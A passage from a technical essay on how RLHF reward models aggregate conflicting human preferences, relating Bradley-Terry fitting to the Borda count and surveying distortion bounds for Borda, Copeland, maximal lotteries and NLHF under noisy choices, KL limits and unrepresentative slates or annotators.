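$$\sum_{a\neq c} p(a,c)\,\log \sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(c)\bigr)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(c)\bigr)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)=(m-1)\,B(a)$$

where B(a) is the Borda score of a, its average vote share against the other options. The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for a if it meets each rival once, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The fit can be wrong about every single pair, but it has to get each option's total right.

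Now add 1/2 to both sides, as if a had also tied with itself. The left side becomes F(r(a)), where

$$F(t)=\sum_{c}\sigma\bigl(t-r(c)\bigr)$$

with the sum over all m options. F is the same function for every option, and it increases with t. An option with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the two orders are identical.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for preference learning from people who disagree. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for the totals to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournaments, and credit a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues with a result close to the modern theorem. The proof doesn't assume that annotators behave as the Bradley-Terry model describes, so it holds even if they have fixed, opposed preferences and never make an error. Some datasets have no best fit.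 For example, if one option wins every comparison, raising its reward always improves the fit. A small penalty on large rewards prevents this, and because it adds another increasing term to F, the order is still Borda's.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a risky medical question directly (A), answer with warnings (B), or refuse (C). Among the annotators, 60% want directness and rank the options A, B, C. The other 40% want caution and rank them B, C, A. The Borda scores are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. With A's reward set to zero, the fitted rewards are 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

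| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model predicts that most people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. Because the model cannot represent two groups, it gives B a higher overall score for always beating C. Whether B is the better choice depends on how much each group minds getting its second or third choice, which these data do not measure.

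Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data. Their options were numbers between 0 and 1. Up to 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. Above 0.8, its utility was either twice its number or zero, depending on a coin toss hidden from the model. The average utility of these higher options still equalled their number, but they lost about half of their comparisons. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, not the average utility.

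The disagreement can also come from the instructions. In the same paper, the researchers trained reward models on a public dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful of two responses and others the more harmless. They tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, the one trained only on the harmlessness data in 4%, and the one trained on both in 25%. The 25% is roughly what a vote between the two standards would produce, although the researchers did not measure the responses' Borda scores in this test.

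The reward model's favorite doesn't automatically become the chatbot's only answer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, as Halpern and colleagues explain, a response that the original model produced with probability π₀(y) ends up with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\tau}$$

where τ is the weight of the penalty. The Borda order determines which responses gain the most relative to where they started, but a rare response with a high score may remain rare. As τ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the Borda winner. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that under their assumptions the same is true of direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They also point out that Chatbot Arena fits a single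 Bradley-Terry model to its users' choices, so it is in effect ranking chatbots by Borda score.

### Opponents affect the score

If some responses appear in comparisons more often than others, the Borda score becomes a weighted average. Suppose the developer draws both members of each pair independently, and draws option c with probability D(c). Halpern and colleagues prove that the rewards then follow the order of

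$$B_D(a)=\sum_c D(c)\,p(a,c)$$

where an option's comparison with itself counts as 1/2. A response scores well if people prefer it to whatever the developer's sampling process tends to produce. For InstructGPT, this was mostly the output of an earlier version of the model.

In the medical example, B scores higher than A only if refusals make up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Below that, B gets too little credit for beating C to make up for losing to A. The frequency of refusals can therefore change whether B scores higher than A, even when the annotators' opinions stay the same.

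Near-duplicates have the same effect. Suppose the slate also includes three rewordings of the direct answer, A, making six options, and annotators compare all pairs equally often. Each version of A wins half its comparisons with the other versions and scores 0.54 overall, while B scores 0.52. A now wins because it comes in more versions. This matters in practice because language models tend to produce many paraphrases of a few basic answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it, so that paraphrases divide one weight among them. Using this remedy requires choosing how to measure closeness.

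The earlier proof that Borda's expected distortion is at most 5 can be adapted to weighted scores, because their weighted average is still 1/2. The winner's social cost is then at most 3c(ô) + 2a, where ô is the point with the lowest social cost and a is the average distance from ô to a sampled response. If the responses come from the same distribution as the annotators, a equals c(ô) and the bound is again 5. The guarantee is weak if most sampled responses are far from everyone.

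All this assumes that the two options in a pair are drawn independently. If the choice of one depends on the other, different options face different sets of opponents, and no single function F applies to all of them. Suppose the developer treats the direct answer as a baseline, and annotators compare B with A and C with A but never B with C. Both B and C win 40% of their comparisons, so the reward model gives them the same score, even though every annotator prefers B to C. With independent draws, B would score higher than C if either ever appeared as an opponent. Gölz and colleagues prove that with correlated pairs and a limit on how far the policy may move from the original model, RLHF's loss of utility can be unbounded.

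Correlation between one person's answers is less of a problem. If an annotator ranks four responses drawn independently, each of the six pairs is still two independent draws. With enough annotators, the rewards approach the same order, although six comparisons from one ranking carry less information than six from different people.

Some developers also replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which counts the number of rivals an option beats by majority. In the medical example, A would then win because it beats both B and C. Discarding the vote shares improves the worst-case guarantee, because Copeland's distortion, unlike Borda's, is bounded on any slate. Finding a majority requires several annotators for each pair.

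The condition that every response has its own score never holds exactly. A real reward model scores all responses to all prompts with one set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if rewards are a linear function of fixed features of the responses, a model can rank a response above one that every annotator prefers to it, which a Borda count cannot do. The proof constructs a bad case and doesn't show how often trained reward models behave this way, but it means the link to Borda is only approximate in practice.

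### Picking the best of a few options

Annotators could instead see k options and pick the best. Developers have good reason to keep k small. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) cites experiments in which raising the number of candidates from three to six led voters to put less effort into learning the candidates' positions and to rely on arbitrary shortcuts.

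They also prove that asking annotators about only a few candidates at a time limits which voting rules can be computed from the answers. Pairs are enough for Borda, but plurality requires a question about the whole slate. For example, two populations might choose among A, B and C. In the first, half the people rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A. In the second, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pairwise vote is a 50–50 tie in both populations, yet nobody in the first ranks B first and nobody in the second ranks A first. Their proof extends this idea to any number of candidates, m. Even someone who knows exactly how the population ranks every group of m − 1 candidates cannot always identify the plurality winner, and in the worst case can do no better than guess at random.

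*Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (Bentert and Skowron, 2019) studies a method in which each voter ranks a random subset of the candidates. Candidates get points for their places in these rankings, and the totals estimate their scores under a positional rule for the full slate. Asking for the best of k random options is the special case where the top place gets 1 point and the others get none.

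To find that positional rule, take an option with j others above it on a voter's full ranking. When it appears, the voter picks it only if the other k − 1 options shown all come from the m − 1 − j below it. The probability is

$$g_m(j)=\binom{m-1-j}{k-1}\Big/\binom{m-1}{k-1}\;\longrightarrow\;(1-x)^{k-1}$$

where x is the option's relative place and the arrow gives the limit for long slates. With 20 options and k = 4, for example, the option in sixth place wins about 38% of its appearances on that voter's questions. For k = 2 the formula gives the Borda count, and for k = m it gives plurality.

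For every fixed k of at least 2, (1 − x)^(k − 1) takes many different values between the top and the bottom of the ballot, so it passes the test in Cheng and colleagues' corollary, and its expected distortion stays bounded when the candidates come from the voters. This is a calculation from their corollary, not a published theorem. The result applies if the developer sorts the options by the share of their appearances that they win. Asking annotators for the worst of k options and penalizing their pick gives 1 − x^(k − 1), which also passes.

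The bound gets weaker as k grows. Repeating the earlier Borda calculation, with a hub and many outlying places, for larger k gives these figures:

| Question | Points for relative place x | Voters outside the hub needed to win | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 (Borda) | 1 − x | 33% | 3 |
| Best of 3 | (1 − x)² | 31% | 3.3 |
| Best of 5 | (1 − x)⁴ | 21% | 4.7 |
| Best of 10 | (1 − x)⁹ | 10% | 9.6 |
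| Best of all m (plurality) | 0 below the top | about 1/m | about m |

With more options in each question, the hub's candidates take votes from one another more often, so a smaller united group can win. The distortion in this example is close to k for large k, so the guarantee requires k to stay fixed as the slate grows. Questions that always show a tenth of the slate would fail the test, because k would grow with the slate.

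Annotators who fully rank the k options avoid this problem. If the developer uses all the pairs in each ranking, the result is a Borda count for any k.

### How many comparisons a Borda count needs

A developer can estimate an option's Borda score by showing it to randomly chosen annotators alongside randomly chosen opponents and recording the share of comparisons it wins. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of N independent results, each between 0 and 1, is likely to be from its true value. The chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For all m options to be within ε of their true scores with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

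$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With 20 options, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is ln(800)/0.005, or about 1,340 independent comparisons per option. Each comparison involves two options, so the total is about 13,400. With 200 options, the number per option rises only to about 1,800, whereas halving the error requires four times as many comparisons.

Even if every estimated score is within 0.05 of the true score, the wrong option can win. The apparent winner's true score may be up to 0.1 below the best one, so it could be as low as 0.4 instead of at least 0.5. Using 0.4 in the earlier proof raises the upper bound on Borda's expected distortion with 20 representative candidates from about 4.7 to about 6.0.

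Rankings reduce the number of questions. If each annotator ranks four random options out of the 20, each of the four is compared with the other three. These comparisons aren't independent, but the average of an option's three results still lies between 0 and 1, so we can count it as one result. About 6,700 such rankings are then enough, half the number of pairwise questions, though each ranking takes more effort.

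The calculation also requires a new, randomly chosen annotator for each question. If the same 40 contractors answer all the questions, asking more questions only brings the estimates closer to the contractors' own Borda scores. Even if those 40 were a random sample of the population and ranked all 20 options perfectly, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee only that their scores are within 0.29 of the population's.

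Public-input studies have the opposite problem, with many participants but few for each prompt. In the first study that Hitzig and colleagues describe, each prompt had about 17 participants on average. With four responses to rank, the guaranteed margin is 0.39, which is too wide to identify a winner unless the participants are nearly unanimous. This margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative. The normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.18 for a single response that is equally likely to take each place. Their follow-up study had 982 participants rank responses to only 140 prompts. If everyone ranked responses to the maximum of 20 prompts, each prompt had about 140 participants on average, and the guaranteed margin falls to 0.13.

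## How much is lost when annotators are inconsistent and disagree?

Collecting more comparisons removes sampling error, but annotators still disagree with one another, and each is inconsistent in that she might answer the same question differently tomorrow. Disagreement makes distortion possible. Inconsistency can reduce distortion because people waver more between options they value almost equally, so how often they choose an option partly shows how strongly they prefer it.

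In the earlier electorate, half the people are nearly indifferent between a and b, while the other half value b at 1 and a at 0. If everyone always picks the option they value more, the vote can be a tie. If people instead choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 5, the nearly indifferent half pick b about 50% of the time and the others pick it 99.3% of the time, so b wins with about 75% of the vote.

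How often a person picks one option over another only partly shows how strongly they prefer it, because the logistic curve flattens out. At β = 5, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0.5 about 92% of the time. They pick it over an option worth 0 about 99% of the time, which is only slightly more often even though the preference is twice as strong.

If one person answered each question many times, independently, a developer could work out that person's utilities, up to a constant. As Gölz and colleagues point out, developers instead get one or a few answers from each of many people, and the totals mix people with different utilities.

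### Random rankings in the metric model

In Goyal and Sarmasarkar's main model, θ sets how reliable the rankings are. A voter who is twice as far from B as from A ranks A higher 80% of the time at θ = 2 and 94% of the time at θ = 4. They use ratios of distances so that the choice of unit doesn't matter. With the usual Bradley-Terry formula, measuring the same distances in miles instead of kilometers would change how often the voter ranks A higher.

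Under this rule, a voter at the same position as a candidate always ranks that candidate first. A voter very far from two candidates is almost equally likely to rank either one higher, even if one is slightly nearer.

This changes the outcome of the two-candidate election with a distortion of 3, in which half the voters are at the better candidate o and half are midway between o and the winner w. The midway voters now split evenly, so w gets only 25% of the vote and loses. To reach 50%, w needs voters closer to it, which lowers its social cost relative to o's. At θ = 2, the worst arrangement has 59% of the voters 71% of the way from o to w, with the rest at o. The social costs are 0.414 for o and 0.586 for w, so the distortion is 1.41.

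Some randomness helps, but Goyal and Sarmasarkar note that too much can destroy useful information. The two-candidate limit falls from 1.46 at θ = 1.2 to 1.41 at θ = 2, then rises to 1.84 at θ = 4 and approaches 3 as errors disappear.

Copeland's winner either beats the optimal candidate o or beats some candidate who beats o, so its distortion is at most the square of the two-candidate limit. At θ = 2 this squared limit is 2, compared with 5 for exact rankings. The squared limit is loose, and it exceeds 5 when θ is above about 8.

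Plurality gains little, because random choices still divide the majority's first places among its many candidates. Its worst-case distortion at θ = 2 is about 1.21m − 1, or 23 for 20 candidates, compared with 39 for exact rankings. Picking a random voter's first choice no longer limits distortion to 3, and its distortion grows at least as fast as m^(1/θ). Each distant candidate has only a small chance of being a voter's first choice, but the combined chance grows with the number of such candidates.

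### Why Borda's distortion stops growing at θ = 2

An arrangement of voters and candidates on a line shows why Borda's distortion grows in proportion to m^(1 − 2/θ) only when θ is above 2. Nearly all the voters and the best candidate o are at 0, and the rival w is at 1. A few voters are at a distant point R, and the other m − 2 candidates are decoys at 2R.

The decoys have to be far away so that voters at 0 rarely rank one above w. If they were next to w, as in the original decoy election, voters who make errors would mix them up with it. A voter at 0 ranks a given decoy above w with probability about (2R)^(−θ), so with m decoys, 2R has to be about m^(1/θ). Each voter at 0 then gives o about two more wins than w, one from the direct comparison and one from decoys that beat w by mistake.

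The voters at R have to make up this difference. But they are almost as far from w as from o, so their ballots barely distinguish the two. Each gives w a lead of about θ/(4R) wins per decoy, or mθ/(4R) in total. For w to win, a share of about 8R/(θm) of the voters must be at R. They are all R away from o, so they raise its social cost to

$$\frac{8R}{\theta m}\cdot R=\frac{8R^2}{\theta m}=\frac{2}{\theta}\,m^{\frac{2}{\theta}-1}$$

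The cost of w is about 1 plus the same amount. If θ is above 2, the cost of o shrinks as the number of candidates grows, and the distortion is about (θ/2)·m^(1 − 2/θ). With 10,000 candidates and θ = 4, it is about 210, compared with 19,999 when voters never err. If θ is 2, the cost of o stays near 1 and the distortion stays near 2. If θ is below 2, electing w takes so many distant voters that o is a poor choice too. Goyal and Sarmasarkar prove that no other arrangement makes the distortion grow faster.

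Errors also leave Borda's guarantee for representative candidates intact. The proof of the limit of 5 used the fact that a voter who ranks w above x is no farther from w than from x. With random rankings this can fail, but if P is the probability that voter i ranks w above x, then

$$P\cdot d(i,w)\le C\,d(i,x),\qquad C=\frac{(\theta-1)^{1-1/\theta}}{\theta}$$

For θ above 1, C is less than 1. Putting this inequality into the earlier proof changes the upper bound on Borda's expected distortion from 5 to 1 + 4C when there are many voters. The bound is 3 at θ = 2 and about 3.3 at θ = 4, and it returns to 5 as errors disappear. This result extends the earlier calculation and is not a published theorem. It suggests that drawing candidates from the voters and allowing for errors are compatible protections.

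### Utilities without distances

Gölz and colleagues drop the assumption of a metric. Each annotator has a utility between 0 and 1 for each option, and one person's utilities need not be related to another's. The options can be anything, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same β for everyone. Distortion is the utility version of the ratio, in the limit of unlimited comparisons.

When voters' choices are not random, Borda's distortion is unbounded here. Even if each voter's utilities sum to 1, the worst-case distortion of plurality, the best deterministic rule, grows in proportion to m², where m is the number of candidates. When choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, several rules have distortion limits that depend only on the model's parameter β.

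The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Consider how far a person's chance of choosing a over b exceeds one half, as her utility difference grows from 0 to 1. The curve starts with slope h = β/4 and then flattens, reaching a height of ℓ = σ(β) − 1/2 when the difference is 1. It therefore lies below the line with slope h and above the line with slope ℓ. For any person and any pair of options, this gives

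$$\sigma\bigl(\beta(u(a)-u(b))\bigr)-\tfrac12\;\le\; h\,u(a)-\ell\,u(b)$$

If she prefers a, the left side is at most h(u(a) − u(b)), and replacing h with the smaller ℓ in front of u(b) can only increase this bound. If she prefers b, the left side is at most −ℓ(u(b) − u(a)), and replacing ℓ with h in front of u(a) can only increase this bound too.

Because the right side is linear, averaging over people turns it into a statement about average utilities. If p(a, b) is the share of choices that a wins against b, and U is average utility,

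$$p(a,b)-\tfrac12\le h\,U(a)-\ell\,U(b)$$

A vote share, which a developer can observe, now constrains average utilities, which nobody can observe.

For maximal lotteries, one application is enough. On average over the lottery's draw, its choice wins at least half the comparisons with any fixed option, including the best option o. The left side is then at least 0, so U(o) is at most h/ℓ times the lottery's expected utility. This ratio is

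$$K=\frac{h}{\ell}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For large β it is about β/2. At β = 5 it is 2.53.

### When no rule can do better

Gölz and colleagues show that K is also a lower bound, using a population in which every pairwise vote is a tie. For example, suppose that β = 5 and 10% of annotators value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 90% value the special option at 0 and each of the rest at 0.044. The 10% nearly always pick the special option, and the 90% pick against it about 55% of the time, so it gets about half the votes against any other option.

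The special option has an average utility of 0.1 and each of the others has about 0.04, so the ratio is 2.52. As the minority shrinks, the ratio approaches 2.53. Every pair is tied, so the comparisons don't show which option is special, and with many options any rule is unlikely to pick it.

This lower bound applies to every voting rule if each annotator answers only one question. If each answers two or more, it applies only to rules that give a probability of at most 1/m to an option that loses to every other option. Borda and maximal lotteries meet this condition, but an unusual rule might not.

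Suppose each person in the example compares the special option with two others, and her two answers are independent given her utilities. The special option wins both comparisons about 27.7% of the time, because the same minority supports it in both. Two independent coin tosses would both come up heads 25% of the time. The excess is evidence of a group with strong preferences, which can't be detected from the separate vote shares. A developer who shuffles the pairs from each ranking into one dataset loses this evidence.

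### Borda can lose about twice as much

Gölz and colleagues prove that Borda's distortion is at most K² by using the straight lines twice, once to compare the Borda winner with a typical option and once to compare a typical option with the best. They also prove that Borda's worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β, twice the figure for maximal lotteries. These bounds left open where the worst case lies between about β and order β².

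In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) close most of this gap. They use one short argument to prove an upper bound of 2K for both Borda and Copeland. This bound is about β for large β.

Let a be the Borda winner, let y be a random opponent, and let f(t) = σ(βt) − 1/2. The winner's score is at least 1/2 and at least as high as the score of o. Adding these two facts gives

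$$\mathbb E\bigl[f(u(o)-u(y))+2f(u(y)-u(a))\bigr]\le 0$$

where the average is over people and opponents. For Copeland, take y to be the option that loses to a but beats o, and the same inequality holds.

For each person, the expression in brackets is at least ℓu(o) − 2hu(a). To see why, first suppose u(a) = 0. If y is worth less than o to her, the gaps from 0 to y and from y to o add up to u(o). Because the curve is steepest near zero, these two smaller gaps together contribute at least f(u(o)), which is at least ℓu(o). If y is worth more than o, the second term alone outweighs the first by at least f(u(y)), which is also at least ℓu(o). Raising u(a) from 0 to its actual value lowers the expression by at most 2hu(a). Averaging over everyone gives ℓU(o) ≤ 2hU(a), so the distortion is at most 2h/ℓ = 2K.

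Alipour and Goyal state their theorem for complete rankings, but for Borda the argument also works when some options appear as opponents more often than others, as long as the developer draws the two options in each pair independently. For β below about 3.8, the older bound, K², is smaller than theirs.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Maximal lotteries (K) | Upper bound for Borda |
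|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The guarantee is worst when annotators are most reliable, because their choices then carry the least information about how much they care. But when annotators are noisy (small β), all vote shares are close to one half, so a developer needs many more comparisons to tell the options apart. The table does not account for this because it assumes unlimited data.

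How often annotators agree doesn't determine β, either. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators could come from inconsistent people with the same utilities or from consistent people with different ones.

The next example shows how Borda loses so much. There are 22 options, namely a, o and 20 interchangeable fillers, and β = 10.

| Share of annotators | Utility of a | Utility of o | Utility of each filler |
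|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Average | 0.024 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Borda elects a, with a score of 0.5072 against 0.5064 for o, although o's average utility is about seven times a's. Most people prefer a very slightly, and slight preferences have the greatest effect relative to their size because the curve is steepest near zero. Being a good second choice also doesn't raise o's score. The last group values o at 0.7 but nearly always picks a filler over it, as it would if o were worthless.

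In direct comparisons, o beats a with 54% of the vote and beats each filler with 50.5%, so maximal lotteries and Copeland would both choose o. But Copeland does badly in other cases because it ignores the size of each majority, and Alipour and Goyal show that its worst-case distortion is also close to β. They also prove that any deterministic rule that uses only pairwise vote shares rounded to a fixed precision has a worst-case distortion of at least about 0.625β for large β. Among rules that use only these rounded shares, choosing a single certain winner leads to higher worst-case distortion than using a lottery.

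Rules that rely on the top or bottom of the ballot do even worse. For plurality, Alipour and Goyal give a lower bound on distortion of roughly half the smaller of e^β and m. With β = 5 and many candidates, this bound exceeds 70. The table lists these results beside the metric ones.

| Rule | Distances, exact rankings | Distances, random rankings | Utilities, random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | proportional to m | at least about half the smaller of e^β and m |
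| Borda | 2m − 1 | proportional to m^(1 − 2/θ) for θ > 2, otherwise bounded | about β |
| Copeland | 5 | bounded for every m, at most 2 at θ = 2 | about β |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | at least proportional to m^(1/(1 + θ)) | at least (β ln m)/6 |
| Random voter's first choice | 3 | at least proportional to m^(1/θ) | proportional to m for a fixed β |

Copeland keeps a limit that doesn't depend on m in both random models, unlike Plurality Veto.

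### When training can move the model only so far

So far, the rule could pick any option. In practice, developers limit how far training may move a model from its starting policy, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the new policy often produces responses that the old one rarely produced. A fair benchmark is then the best policy within the same limit.

Under such a limit, Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β. Their example has three responses, a, b and c. A large majority values c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0, while a tiny minority values b at 1 and the others at 0. The best response is c, but the starting model almost never produces it, and the limit prevents training from making it common. That leaves a choice between a and b, which the starting model produces equally often.

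The comparison data come from a different distribution, in which a and b are nearly always compared with c, and nearly always lose. At β = 10, a majority member picks a over c about 0.012% of the time and b over c about 0.005% of the time, so the majority's clear preference for a hardly shows in the data. If 0.016% of the annotators belong to the minority, their support for b is enough to give b a higher reward than a. RLHF then moves almost all the probability to b, whose average utility is about 0.00016, compared with 0.1 for a, so the distortion is about 640. At β = 5, the same calculation gives a distortion of about 9.

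No three rewards can reproduce these comparisons, so the model fits the common pairs and gets the rare one wrong. Most annotators would choose a over b if asked directly. With the correlated pairs described earlier, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed β.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) avoids this failure. It trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the KL limit. Without the limit, this is the maximal lotteries rule. The one-step proof of the bound K still works when the limit is added, because the best policy within the limit is one of the opponents the trained policy has to match. In the example, NLHF would favor a, which beats b with about 73% of the vote.

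The bound holds for any starting policy, any KL limit and any sampling distribution in which every response sometimes appears. But the error from limited data becomes large if some responses appear very rarely.

Halpern and colleagues explain that when developers penalize distance from the starting model instead of setting a fixed limit on it, NLHF's guarantee compares the trained policy with the best policy that is no farther from that model. A heavy penalty weakens this guarantee, because if training hardly changes the model, the comparison includes only other policies close to the starting model.

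### The case for RLHF

Gölz and colleagues' exponential example depends on a large mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and the responses that the starting model produces. They left open how badly RLHF can do when the two distributions are the same. For that case, they knew only the lower bound of about β.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study that question for RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps the fitted rewards within a fixed range. They prove that if the comparisons come from the starting policy, the distortion is at most a constant times β. This growth rate is the best possible, but the constant is no smaller than Borda's, so NLHF still has the better guarantee.

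If the distributions differ, the distortion depends on how much. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to a response. In what Oko and colleagues call a representative regime for the strength of the KL penalty, the worst-case distortion is proportional to βB, up to logarithmic factors. B is about 4.6 if the largest ratio is 100, and about 13.8 if it is a million. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

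The exponential result is therefore a warning about data collection more than a judgment of RLHF. A developer who collects comparisons of the current model's own responses is close to the favorable case, while one who reuses comparisons of another model's responses may be far from it. The favorable bounds also assume clipping, so they don't show that a matched distribution is enough without clipping.

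All these guarantees concern the average over the whole population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a policy with good average utility can still serve some groups badly. Their method can give different users different lotteries. They prove that, with enough data, it achieves the bound K within every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. A group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favorite response and the KL limit allows the model to give that response every time.

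In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person as training data, the method's distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary NLHF. Both figures are small, but four coffees are a mild test. Because the comparisons were simulated, the experiment also doesn't test whether real people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

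### Distances and utilities give different numbers

Borda's limit of 5 for representative candidates is close to its limit of 5.07 at β = 5 only by coincidence. The limit of 5 is an average over random slates for voters who rank without error, while the limit of 5.07 covers the worst possible slate and depends on how noisy the choices are.

The ratios also measure different things. Suppose that a person's utility from an option is 1 minus her distance from it. If the best option is 0.1 away from people on average and the winner is 0.3 away, the ratio of distances is 3 but the ratio of utilities is 0.9/0.7, or 1.29. If the best option is 0.8 away and the winner 0.9, the ratio of distances is 1.13 but the ratio of utilities is 2. A given gap between the winner and the best option increases distortion in distances most when the best option is nearly perfect, and it increases distortion in utilities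 most when all options are poor.

The metric also rules out many disagreements that the utility model allows. Gölz and colleagues give the example of two people who both like x, one of whom also likes y. If liking something means being close to it, then by the triangle inequality the other person must be fairly close to y too. Two annotators can easily agree about a chatbot's medical advice and disagree about its jokes, and a distance-based bound applies to them only if some arrangement of points fits both the agreement and the disagreement.

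The bounds for utilities assume nothing about where the candidates come from. In the 22-option example, the fillers could be the output of any model. Drawing the options from the annotators' own preferences might lower the losses in the utility model too, but Gölz and colleagues and Alipour and Goyal prove their theorems only for arbitrary slates.

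## What if the candidate policies do not represent the people ranking them?

In the distance model, Borda's limit of 5 depends on drawing the candidates from the same population as the voters. When a developer trains a chatbot, the candidates are usually responses from a language model, and the voters are annotators the developer recruited. The responses may not match the annotators' views, which may also differ from those of the people who will use the system.

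A better voting rule can limit the damage from an unrepresentative slate, because the guarantees of Copeland and Plurality Matching hold for any slate. Changing the rule cannot make up for unrepresentative annotators, however, since their ballots carry no information about anyone else.

### What language models leave off the slate

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the responses people prefer with the responses models produce. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among four responses. The researchers prepared two that expressed opposite values and one in between. The fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. The values came from the two main dimensions of the World Values Survey. One runs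 from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression.

In every country, people's scores clustered around the balanced responses, but a substantial number leaned towards each combination of values. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely. In English, almost all the answers fell in the secular and self-expressive region of the scale, which contained only 41% of the people's scores. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

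The 41% may overstate the gap. Each person's score is an average of choices on about 14 prompts across the two dimensions, while each model's score is an average of three times as many, so chance alone would spread the people's scores out more than the models' scores.

The researchers also sampled four responses independently from one model to form a slate. Averaged over the models, the slate included at least one response with traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one with survival values 30% of the time. Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably help. These figures date from 2025, so newer models may differ.

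Distortion can hide this problem. If four responses are nearly identical, any winner is nearly as good as the best of the four, and the distortion is close to 1 under any rule. The loss comes from leaving better responses off the ballot. To measure it, we have to compare the winner with ô, the best location in the whole space, as the calculations for Borda below do.

Training may also narrow later slates. Halpern and colleagues describe "preference collapse", in which a model mostly produces a small set of responses that the reward model scores highly. If the developer then samples the next candidates from that model, minority views may become even rarer on the ballot.

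### Annotators who do not match the users

The number of annotators is a poor guide to whether they represent the users. Zhang and colleagues point out that some preference datasets come from unrepresentative annotators. Their survey also suggests that balancing the panel by country is not enough, because people within each country disagree so much.

Suppose 90% of users are at one location and 10% are at another, a distance of 1 away, with one candidate at each. If all the annotators come from the smaller group, they unanimously choose its candidate. The winner's average distance from the users is 0.9 and the loser's is 0.1, so the distortion for the users is 9. A perfect voting rule would make the same choice, and so would a panel a thousand times larger drawn from the same group.

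The harm is limited if the panel includes everyone in roughly the right proportions. Let ρ be a number such that each group's share of the annotators is at most ρ times its share of the users, and at least 1/ρ times that share. Switching from annotators to users then changes any candidate's social cost by at most a factor of ρ. If a rule has a distortion of at most D for the annotators, its distortion for the users is at most

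$$\rho^2 D$$

With D = 3 and ρ = 2, the limit is 12. A developer who knows each group's true share can give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. But if a group is missing, ρ is infinite and there are no answers from that group to reweight.

### How Borda's guarantee weakens as the slate drifts

The 2017 two-candidate bounds of Cheng and colleagues cover the cases where the candidate and voter distributions match exactly and where they differ arbitrarily. They do not show how the loss grows as the two distributions gradually diverge. For the Borda count with many candidates, the calculations here address that question by extending the argument behind the bound of 10. These calculations are not published theorems.

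Let H(r) be the share of voters farther than r from ô, as before, and let A(r) be the share of candidates farther than r from ô. Take a candidate who is more than 3r from ô. Every voter within r of ô ranks all the candidates within r above this outsider. On those ballots, the inner candidates lead the outsider by an average of at least (1 − A)/2 points. On all other ballots, the worst possibility is that the outsider comes first and the inner candidates come last, which puts them behind by an average of 1 − (1 − A)/2. The inner candidates are ahead overall if

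$$(1-H)\,\frac{1-A}{2} > H\left(1-\frac{1-A}{2}\right)$$

which simplifies to

$$A(r)+2H(r)<1$$

Whenever this holds, the winner is within 3r of ô.

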